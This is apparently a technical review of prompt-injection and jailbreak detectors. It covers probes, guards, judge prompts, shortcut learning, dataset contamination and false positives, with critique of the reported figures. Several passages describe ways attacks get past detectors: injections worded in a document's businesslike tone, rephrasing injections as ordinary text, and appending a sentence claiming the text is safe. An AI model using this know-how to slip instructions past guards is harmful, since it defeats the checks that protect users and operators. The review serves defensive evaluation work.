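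The July 2026 revision of *Beyond Pattern Matching* also reports a more dramatic result, but it comes from a different kind of detector and is little evidence about similarity to stored attacks. This detector looks for a sudden change of writing style within one document, on the theory that a planted instruction has a different author. It measures nine features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping stretches of 50 tokens, and flags a document if neighbouring stretches differ too much. Its F1 fell from 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark, where the planted text used blatant devices such as capital letters, to 0.000 on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained planted instructions in the same businesslike tone as the text around them.

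The two scores also come from different systems. The 1.000 was for the style detector combined with a set of pattern rules, which scored 0.889 on their own, while the 0.000 was for the style detector alone. The nearest like-for-like comparison is for the rules, the style detector and the phrase-matching detector combined. Their score fell from 1.000 on the first benchmark to 0.815 on the second, where they caught 22 of the 30 planted instructions and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The developer had built the first benchmark knowing what the detectors measured, so a perfect score on it was not good evidence that they would catch other people's attacks.

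### Matching the technique instead of the text

If wording is too superficial, a detector could instead compare what Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, call the "essence" of an attack. Their system uses a language model to list the strategies in each known jailbreak and condense them into a short summary, which might describe using a fictional character to get around the rules. The system then embeds and stores the summary.

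The model summarises each new message in the same way, and the system compares the summary with the stored ones by cosine similarity. If any similarity is above 0.5, the system retrieves up to five of the closest attacks. A language model then receives the original message, its summary and the retrieved examples, and judges whether the user's actual question is harmful. If no similarity is above 0.5, the system classifies the message without examples.

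Xiang and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks they had transformed in eight ways, including translation, encoding and storytelling. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their aim despite the defence. Their harmless test messages were deliberately difficult, consisting of questions that only sound dangerous and innocent requests written using jailbreak techniques. The last row below is an embedding-based defence they took from *Rapid Response*.

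| Version | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Original texts embedded instead of summaries | 21.55% | 22.07% |
| Summaries compared by threshold alone, without the judge | 35.41% | 36.29% |
| Embedding defence from *Rapid Response* | 44.69% | 12.27% |

The full system's results probably overstate its performance somewhat, because they come from the best of the settings tried. Other thresholds and numbers of examples gave attack success rates of about 9–12% and false-positive rates of about 3–10%. The system also depends on a capable model. With two smaller ones, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded. It also loses much of the speed and light computation of matching, since a language model must summarise and then judge each message.

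Without the judge, the system only matches inputs against stored attacks, and it does badly both at catching attacks and at passing harmless inputs. This is because the stored summaries describe techniques without their purposes. Xiang and colleagues tell the model to describe the general strategy, and a quality check looks for summaries that describe the specific harm instead. A novelist who asks for a villain's monologue and an attacker who hides a forbidden request in a story may therefore get nearly the same summary. Abstraction replaces one proxy, wording, with another, technique. Technique changes less when someone translates or encodes an attack, and matching on it gives the judge relevant examples, but the system still needs the judge to tell the novelist from the attacker.

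Xiang and colleagues also tested two automated tools that repeatedly revise jailbreaks. The tools succeeded 98% and 12% of the time against an undefended model, but neither succeeded against the full system. This is encouraging, though both tools are general-purpose. An attacker targeting this system might instead try to influence the summary, which the model writes from text the attacker controls.

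Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't defend against attacks whose essence isn't yet in the store. The line planted in the meeting notes would also be hard for it to detect, because the line uses no role-play, encoding or other trick that the system could summarise. Its summary would presumably look like that of any request to send a file.

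## Why does training on collections of known attacks teach the wrong features?

A trained classifier can weigh thousands of features of a text at once instead of comparing it with stored attacks, and some of those features might track what the sender wants. But training strengthens any feature that predicts the label, and in the usual collections of attacks, the dataset a text came from often predicts its label perfectly.

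### What training rewards

A linear probe turns a weighted sum of a text's features into p, the probability that the text is malicious. A simple training method goes through the labeled examples one at a time and, after each, changes every weight by

Δw = η(y − p)h

Here y is the label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless), h is the strength of the feature in that example, and η sets the size of the step. The change depends on how wrong the prediction was and how strong the feature was, but not on why the feature goes with the label.

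Suppose two features appear in every malicious training text and in no harmless one. One reflects the sender's aim and the other the layout of the files the attacks came from. If the layout feature is twice as strong, its weight grows twice as fast, so it adds four times as much to the score. Once the predictions are nearly right, the error y − p is close to zero and the weights almost stop changing, so the score keeps depending mainly on layout. The classifier has learned a shortcut, which is a surface cue it relies on because it predicted the label in the training data.

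Public datasets contain many of these cues. Fomin's collection includes about 10,000 attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, all labeled malicious. They all contain the same system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot. A classifier that flags any text containing this prompt gets all of them right, whatever the user wrote after it.

Some common tests reward the shortcut even more directly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a set-up from earlier work on probes, which combines one harmless dataset with one malicious dataset and holds back a fifth of the texts for testing. Probes get nearly perfect accuracy, but they can do so by recognizing which dataset a text came from, without detecting malice. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that probes came close to their best performance on some public safety datasets after only 32 labeled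 examples. They explain that in many of these datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label.

Generated training examples can also teach the wrong features. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), developers of guards that check replies often get their harmless examples from models trained to refuse and their harmful ones from models without that training. A guard could then learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a reply is harmless.

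Researchers had already seen this problem in other fields. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on simple patterns of wording and syntax. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) collected many such cases and popularized the term "shortcut learning".

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

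The standard way to test a classifier is five-fold cross-validation. The developer shuffles all the texts, splits them into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Each part contains texts from every dataset, so a classifier that has only learned to recognise which dataset a text came from passes easily.

A leave-one-dataset-out test trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. Researchers already used the method for other kinds of distribution shift. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, applied it to his 18 datasets, using linear probes on the activations of four language models:

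| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leaving one dataset out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The probe on Llama-3.1-8B ranked a harmless text above a malicious one in 4 of every 1,000 pairs under cross-validation, and in 88 of every 1,000 when the dataset was left out of training. Six of the datasets come with official test sets. The probe hadn't trained on those either, but its AUC on them was 0.997 because their texts came from the same sources as the training texts.

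The averages hide large differences between datasets. On one mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of openly harmful requests, had detection rates of 90.8% and 42.8% when left out of training. The same dataset can also give opposite results with different models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the tool-based injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

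A developer might see false positives rise as they did on the archive of Enron emails. The probe's false-positive rate on those emails was 0.8% when the training data included other emails from the archive, and 17.4% when it didn't. One likely reason is that two of the remaining datasets consist largely or partly of emails with planted instructions, so without Enron the probe may have learned to treat emails in general as suspicious.

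The Enron result also points to a weakness in the method. Leaving out a dataset changes the training data as well as the test, and it can create a shortcut that the full classifier wouldn't have had. The pooled AUC also compares scores from 17 different classifiers (Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for this test), which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AUC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655.

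Datasets with only one label don't account for the whole gap either. In five datasets that contain both labels, cross-validation still overstated performance by 12.5 points on average. These datasets don't all use the same definition of "malicious", and one includes politically biased prompts among its attacks. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy on a new dataset because the labelers used a different definition, even if the classifier used no shortcut.

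In other respects the test is too easy. When AdvBench is left out, HarmBench stays in the training data, and vice versa. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset at a time changed accuracy by only about one point.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) found a similar problem with different detectors and data. It used four datasets, training detectors on one and testing them on another. When trained on one of these datasets, an ordinary classifier had an average false-positive rate of 47%. The study's own method averaged 33% but missed more attacks.

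Other researchers have begun to adopt leave-one-dataset-out testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how poorly calibrated injection detectors are, cites the criticism of standard splits as background. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector on 16 public benchmarks, includes the test among its checks, but its main result comes from splitting the texts row by row. The test does not measure how well a classifier handles attackers who adapt, since every text in it existed before the classifier did.

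### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin tested whether a shortcut was available by training a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This shows that the activations contain information about the source, but not that the safety classifier uses it. The datasets also differ in topic and type of attack, so a classifier that detected intent perfectly might be able to identify many of them too.

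A closer check requires looking at individual features. The numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated things. Fomin therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 entries, and about 47 are active at each token. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play.

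Fomin then trained a safety classifier on these features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when a dataset was missing. The "retention" of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

where wⱼ is its weight after training on everything, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, and the minimum picks the dataset whose absence hurts it most.

Imagine a feature that responds to email subject lines, with a weight of 4.0 in the full classifier:

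| Dataset left out | Weight | Share of the full weight |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Harmless questions | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| Emails with planted instructions | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Subject lines have a retention of 0.10, meaning they counted as evidence of malice almost entirely because one dataset contained malicious emails. If most of the remaining emails were harmless office mail, the weight might turn negative, and a subject line would make a text look safer.

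Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for Gemma-3-27B. Eight of Llama's 14 were about as common in harmless texts as in malicious ones. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious texts, so a developer who checked only whether features were more common in attacks would have considered them useful. One of these six kept 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

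The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Also, retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, which is related to whether it is a shortcut but isn't the same. A feature that detects a real kind of attack will have low retention if only one dataset contains that attack, so it can be wrongly counted as a shortcut. The measure can also miss a shortcut if several datasets share the same quirk, such as a popular jailbreak template, because the feature keeps its weight when any one of them is missing.

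### Do the shortcuts cause the gap?

Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the poor results on new datasets. The average AUC on left-out datasets with both kinds of text went from 0.867 to 0.866, with one dataset gaining 2.8 points and another losing 2.4. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry much the same information, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

This explanation is plausible, since the classifier has more than 100,000 features and many could encode the same format. But we would also expect this result if those 14 features had never mattered much. The weights as a whole were also fairly stable, and 179 of the 200 largest kept the same sign whichever dataset was missing. So the evidence that these classifiers do worse on unfamiliar datasets is good, but the evidence about which features cause this is weaker.

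Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, most of them designed to stop a classifier from depending on where its data came from. The table gives the change in the average result on left-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training features so that a second network can't name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting each dataset by the inverse of its size | −1.0 |
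| Weighting by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless texts | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The weighting and balancing methods fail because they change only how much each text counts. When a dataset contains only attacks, a classifier can still predict the label by recognising that a text came from that dataset.

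Any method that hides a text's source dataset from the classifier is likely to remove part of the signal the classifier needs, because 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one label. If every dataset had only one label, knowing the dataset would mean knowing the label, so a representation with no information about the dataset would have no information about malice either.

The removal of 16 directions, each a particular weighted combination of the activations, gives some support to this account. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only about 0.02 points, so the damage came from removing these particular ones. The safety classifier's own direction also overlapped with them, with 9.2% of its length inside the space they span, compared with 0.4% for random directions. One set of email injections gained 21.4 points from the removal, while InjecAgent lost 34.4.

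Fomin thinks this means the signals for dataset and danger partly overlap, but says it doesn't prove that one depends on the other. Most of the safety direction lies outside the removed space, so a better method might still separate the two signals. Fomin's search for good settings was also limited, particularly for the method with a second network, whose results varied from run to run.

Adding more data also requires choosing which data to add. In a follow-up on the same datasets, *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) found that ordinary similarity between two datasets' activations was almost useless for predicting whether adding one would help a probe. They did better when they put a question before every prompt, asking whether it was malicious, and compared how the activations changed. This method picked the best dataset to add 94.7% of the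 time. Datasets with similar activations may therefore teach a probe quite different things.

### Released guards and judge prompts

Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with released guards and with the same model acting as a judge. The probe had never trained on the dataset it was scoring. The rows below show detection rates in percent, and the two rows in each pair have the same false-positive rate.

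| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

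Fomin says in the summary that the probe outperforms all three other detectors on indirect injections at equal false-positive rates. The table supports this for Llama Guard 3 and the judge, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe. The probe's clearest advantage is that it caught more than half of every type of attack at the two looser settings. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 couldn't be tested on InjecAgent because they can't read the tool definitions in its prompts.

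Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on extraction attacks is somewhat suspect. Detectors from ProtectAI and Deepset also caught 100% of them. These attacks are the password attempts that share one system prompt, so a detector that reacts to that prompt would flag every attempt regardless of what the attacker wrote.

The two detectors otherwise failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts, but it also flagged only 8% of indirect injections and none of the openly harmful requests. Deepset's flagged nearly everything, including 82.4% of the harmless texts.

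A judge isn't trained on collections of attacks, but its results depended heavily on how Fomin worded its instructions. With the plainest instructions, it caught 11.0% of the injections in a mixture of indirect injections and harmless texts, with 1.4% false positives. Naming the threat raised detection to 23.5%, and three worked examples raised it to 46.0%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised it to 93.0%, but the judge then flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 91.1% of the ordinary emails in one dataset. The probe caught 68.2% with 3.4% false positives. All of these judges ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what a large current model could do with the same instructions.

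### Familiar prompts and new ones

A guard can also do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the test prompts or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Such a guard may have memorised the right answers, which is different from recognising a dataset's style.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that this model generalised best.

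These accuracies aren't quite comparable. By the study's totals, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set. The totals also allow a rough calculation of detection rates on harmful prompts alone. The results are ranges because the study doesn't report how each guard did on the 10 harmless new prompts:

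| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's performance fell sharply on both measures. Llama Guard dropped 26 points on one measure, but its detection rate barely changed. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian's detection rate may not have fallen at all, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in the first place and passed just 65.7% of the harmless ones.

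Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's result. The public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023 and have circulated widely, so a later guard could easily have trained on some of them. Young also reports that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which scored best on public prompts, had the largest drops.

The new prompts were probably also harder. Most present a request as academic research or company business, whereas the public benchmark prompts tend to ask openly for something harmful. Young wrote the new prompts to test these disguises and acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles expected to succeed. Ten of them are blunt attempts to override a model's instructions, much like the public jailbreaks. Results on those ten would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Young's breakdown of errors omits them.

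Some of the labels are debatable too. One category of new prompts includes a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and Young apparently expected guards to block most of that category. Other prompts ask a shop to bend its returns policy, which few guards would classify as dangerous. Young reports that the annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard's output could contradict all of them and still be what its developer intended, if the guard follows a different policy. Young accepts that these results can't prove contamination.

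*GuardNet* (2026) goes further and attributes the scores of ProtectAI's detector to memorisation. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on prompts from JailbreakBench. But ProtectAI built the detector to find injections, and the JailbreakBench prompts are half harmless and half openly harmful requests. In Fomin's comparison, the detector also flagged none of the openly harmful requests. It could have scored zero on JailbreakBench without having memorised anything, if it treated such requests as outside its task.

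A better test of contamination would use new prompts that make the same requests as the public ones, in the same style and with the same labels. A large drop in performance on the new prompts could then be due to memorisation or reliance on the exact wording of the old prompts, but not to greater difficulty or a different policy.

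## Which surface cues do detectors react to, in attacks and in harmless text?

A classifier that does badly on unfamiliar data has probably learned something other than intent, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show what. To find out, a researcher has to change one feature of a text and keep the rest the same. Several recent studies do this for phrasing, harmful topics, alarming words and format.

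### Phrasing

*False Sense of Security* trained probes on seven open models. Each probe learned from one collection of malicious prompts and from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of held-out prompts from the same sources. On new sources, they detected 0–30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4–43.4% of those in AdvBench. They also wrongly flagged 5–21% of the prompts in a second set of ordinary instructions. This test is harsher than Fomin's because each probe learned from only one malicious dataset.

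The study also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short runs of words. For each word w in a text, such a classifier adds

log( P(w | malicious) / P(w | harmless) )

to the text's score, where P(w | malicious) is the word's frequency in the malicious training prompts. A word that is ten times as common in malicious prompts adds 2.3, whatever the words around it mean. On held-out prompts from the same sources, these classifiers were 84–100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The usual test therefore can't distinguish a probe from a word count. This doesn't prove that the probes count words, since two classifiers can both score near 100% for different reasons.

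The next experiment separates a prompt's form from its content. A language model replaced the harmful words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data and between 8% and 37% accurate on the swapped prompts.

An accuracy of 8% on the swapped prompts means that the probe still flagged 92% of them, because the paper's later analysis counts "harmless" as the right answer. The paper's wording is confusing because an earlier passage suggests that a probe that detected actual harm would do badly on these prompts, which would make low accuracy a good result.

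Finally, a language model paraphrased the swapped prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence form. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently been reacting to the malicious prompts' phrasing, including the words the swap had left unchanged.

The comparison covers harmful content in its original form and harmless content in both that form and a new one. It doesn't cover harmful content in a new form, so the last result is a little ambiguous. These probes called most of HarmBench harmless, so they may call almost anything unfamiliar harmless, including a paraphrase.

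### Do the model's states lack harmfulness?

These results don't show that a language model's internal states contain little information about harm. The paper leans toward that conclusion when it discusses a two-dimensional plot of the states, in which the malicious prompts and their harmless versions fall in the same place. But the plot is weak evidence, as Ayub and Majumdar's plots of embeddings were, because harmfulness could lie along a direction that the plot leaves out.

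When asked outright whether prompts were safe, three of the same models correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of the malicious prompts and at least 99.8% of the ordinary instructions. To give these answers, a model must compute something related to harm. The swapped prompts would have been a better test, because a model could answer correctly on the public datasets partly by recognising them.

A simpler explanation is that the probes learned sentence form as a shortcut, which they could do if form predicts the label in the training pairs as well as harm does. The study found much the same failure with other layers, other kinds of classifier, and models without instruction tuning. This rules out some technical explanations but not this one, because all these probes learned from the same kind of pairs.

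Two studies described below used a more direct test, changing the pairs, and in both, probes learned distinctions they had missed before. The results in *False Sense of Security* therefore support a conclusion about what the probes learned, but not about what the states contain.

The states may still add less to the text than one would hope. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared probes on 15 models with classifiers that receive only the text. Their test set had 2,248 requests whose surface pointed the wrong way, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent words. All the classifiers in this table learned from the same 4,000 examples:

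| Classifier | AUC on reworded requests |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Ordinary text embeddings | 0.794 |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 0.809 |

All three types of detector had an AUC of at least 0.96 on requests that resembled their training data. The probe's one clear advantage over the embedding classifier was a 0.11 higher AUC on harmful requests with a persuasive justification. Otherwise, most of the information it got from the states was also available from the text.

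### Harmful topic

Requests for help committing a crime and requests for help preventing it can share most of their vocabulary. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can separate them. Language models wrote pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or moderation. 450 pairs remained after manual review.

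Schwarz adapted the probe from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), which reports that a single direction in the activations separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models. To find the direction, one averages the activations for each class and subtracts:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A text's score is v · h, where h is the text's list of activations. Because v is the difference between the two sets' average activations, it includes everything that differs on average between them. Schwarz's harmful examples came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. These sets differ in topic as well as harm, so v should reflect both.

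Across five models, the probes' AUC was 0.996–0.999 on a broad test of harmful and harmless requests, but it fell to 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. Schwarz set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests from AdvBench. On the matched pairs, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones.

The probes hadn't missed the difference between the requests altogether. In 83–93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its own partner. An invented example shows why this isn't enough:

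| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Within each pair, the harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one, but the legitimate request about malware scores higher than the harmful request about fraud. A threshold of 0.55 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the malware analyst's legitimate request. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lets the analyst's request through but misses the fraud request. The score depends mostly on the topic and only slightly on the requested action.

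Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations. They blocked fewer harmless requests, but at their own thresholds they caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Training on the labels of the matched pairs recovered the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the three models Schwarz tried, which again suggests that the problem lies in the training data rather than the activations. The evidence is limited because the pairs are synthetic and only three of the five original probes met all the criteria Schwarz set in advance, while the other two gave mixed results.

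In prompt injection, reliance on a harmful topic would cause misses, because a planted instruction may ask for something quite ordinary. *Confidently Wrong* tests this with a two-by-two design. The instruction is either harmful or harmless in its wording, and it stands either alone or inside a document. The table gives the average scores of three released detectors:

| Detector | Wording of the instruction | Alone | In a document |
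|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Harmless | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmless | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Harmless | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Harmful | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A harmlessly worded instruction inside a document is a real injection, but all three detectors gave it an average score of 0.07 or less. Putting an instruction into a document hardly raised any score and usually lowered it.

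The study concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content instead of the structure of an injection. Its best evidence is that the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score for instructions on their own rose from 0.001 to 0.105 when the wording was harmful. But 0.105 is far below the vendor's default threshold of 0.5. The average could come from a tenth of the instructions scoring near 1 and the rest near 0, or from all of them scoring about 0.1. Only in the first case would the detector block anything at its default threshold.

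The two groups of instructions probably differ in more than harm. In the study's data, the harmful ones concern scams and misinformation, while the harmlessly worded ones ask for output such as translations, emoji or encoded text. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 scored the two groups almost the same when the instructions stood alone. ProtectAI's detector scored the harmlessly worded group higher, the opposite of what the conclusion predicts.

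Detection rates support the conclusion better, at least for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. With its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it caught 31.7% of the planted instructions with harmful content and 4.0% of those without. In another test, software that rephrased injections as ordinary document text got most of them past two of the detectors, though many of the rephrased injections no longer worked.

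ProtectAI's detector seems to have a different weakness. Ordinary prose around an instruction apparently lowers its score. The study placed the same harmlessly worded instructions in 600 characters of surrounding text. The average score was 0.007 when that text was a coherent document and 0.600 when it was meaningless padding, so length can't explain the difference. It is uncertain how well this carries over to long documents, because the median text with a planted instruction in the study's main test had only 19 tokens.

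### How confident are the misses?

*Confidently Wrong* also asks how sure a detector is when it misses an attack. The answer matters if an operator sends only borderline scores to a human reviewer. The study defines the severity of a detector's misses as

S = (1 / |M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the score of attack i. A severity of 1 means that every missed attack had a score of 0. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever the study could estimate it, while the share of missed attacks varied from 1% to 97%.

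This result is less striking than it looks, because a missed attack has a score below the threshold t, so S can't be lower than 1 − t. The thresholds in the study were between 0.004 and 0.028. At 0.004, severity has to be above 0.996 even if every miss is borderline. The study acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases. A reviewer who looked only at scores near 0.5 would still never see them.

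The study also makes a claim about calibration, which is how closely a detector's scores match the real frequency of attacks. The usual measure, calibration error, groups texts by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of attacks in it. When the larger Prompt Guard 2 scored documents with harmful planted instructions, its calibration error was a seemingly good 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

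The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every text 0 would catch no attacks and still have an overall error of only about 0.072, the share of attacks in the set. A low overall error is therefore no evidence that a detector catches attacks. It is even less informative in real traffic, where attacks are rarer.

The calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone measures how low the attacks scored, which is useful to know but isn't calibration in the ordinary sense. When every text is an attack, the error is one minus the average score, so the attacks scored about 0.09 on average. A detector that gave all 838 texts a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on the whole set but have an error of 0.928 on the attacks.

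### Trigger words

Classifiers for toxic comments misjudged harmless text because of single words well before chatbots became common. In their training data, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments, so the classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements in which people used these words to describe themselves. One remedy was to add harmless comments containing the same words to the training data.

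XSTest, a test set for exaggerated caution, includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40–80% of these prompts. Schwarz's probes flagged few of them but blocked most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. A detector that rarely reacts to alarming words can therefore still block legitimate requests because of their topic.

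NotInject tests injection detectors in the same way, using 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. *Confidently Wrong* set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, then ran it on NotInject. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and the smaller one 13%. A general language model acting as a judge flagged 2.9%.

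The study found the same sensitivity in attacks. It took about 210 malicious texts and added a sentence to each, telling the detector that the text was safe. The average score rose from 0.029 to 0.353 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 0.176 to 0.666 for ProtectAI's detector. The added sentence was full of words that are common in injections, so its vocabulary explains the increases better than any understanding of the trick does. The judge's average score fell from 0.049 to 0.017, presumably because it gave some weight to the sentence's claim.

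Activation probes can also react to a few words in a long conversation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified harmless discussions of strategy in a game as harmful because of isolated high-risk words. A probe designed to use more of the context classified some of these conversations correctly, but most of the probes failed in other cases.

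PIGuard, an injection detector first released as InjecGuard, comes from the same line of work as NotInject. Its developers ran single words and word pieces through a first version of the detector to find those it flagged on their own. They then generated harmless texts containing these words and retrained the detector on those texts. This is similar to the remedy for toxicity classifiers, except that the developers used the detector itself to find which words needed harmless examples.

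Training a detector on harmless texts with alarming words can shift its false alarms to other cues, such as role-play. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on examples that included many harmless requests that sound harmful. They set its threshold so that it flagged as many such requests as the model itself refused. At that threshold, the share of harmful requests the probe caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. But the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whereas the models refused about 4% of these. One flagged request was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, set inside a fictional system upgrade.

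### Format

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied agents in AgentDojo, a simulation of four applications such as online banking and email. They trained probes to recognise the moment when an agent has just read an injection. In the usual test, the harmless examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer, so position and length help predict the label.

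To measure these clues, Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing lengths. It had no access to the words or the model's activations. On applications that also appeared in its training data, its AUC was 0.96–0.98, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00 in the usual test.

They then compared each attack with harmless versions of the same moment. One version was the same conversation without the injection. Another contained a harmless notice in the formatted block that had held the attack, and a third contained a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows how much the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, taking the median of six models:

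| Text at the same moment | Usual training | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% |
| No injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

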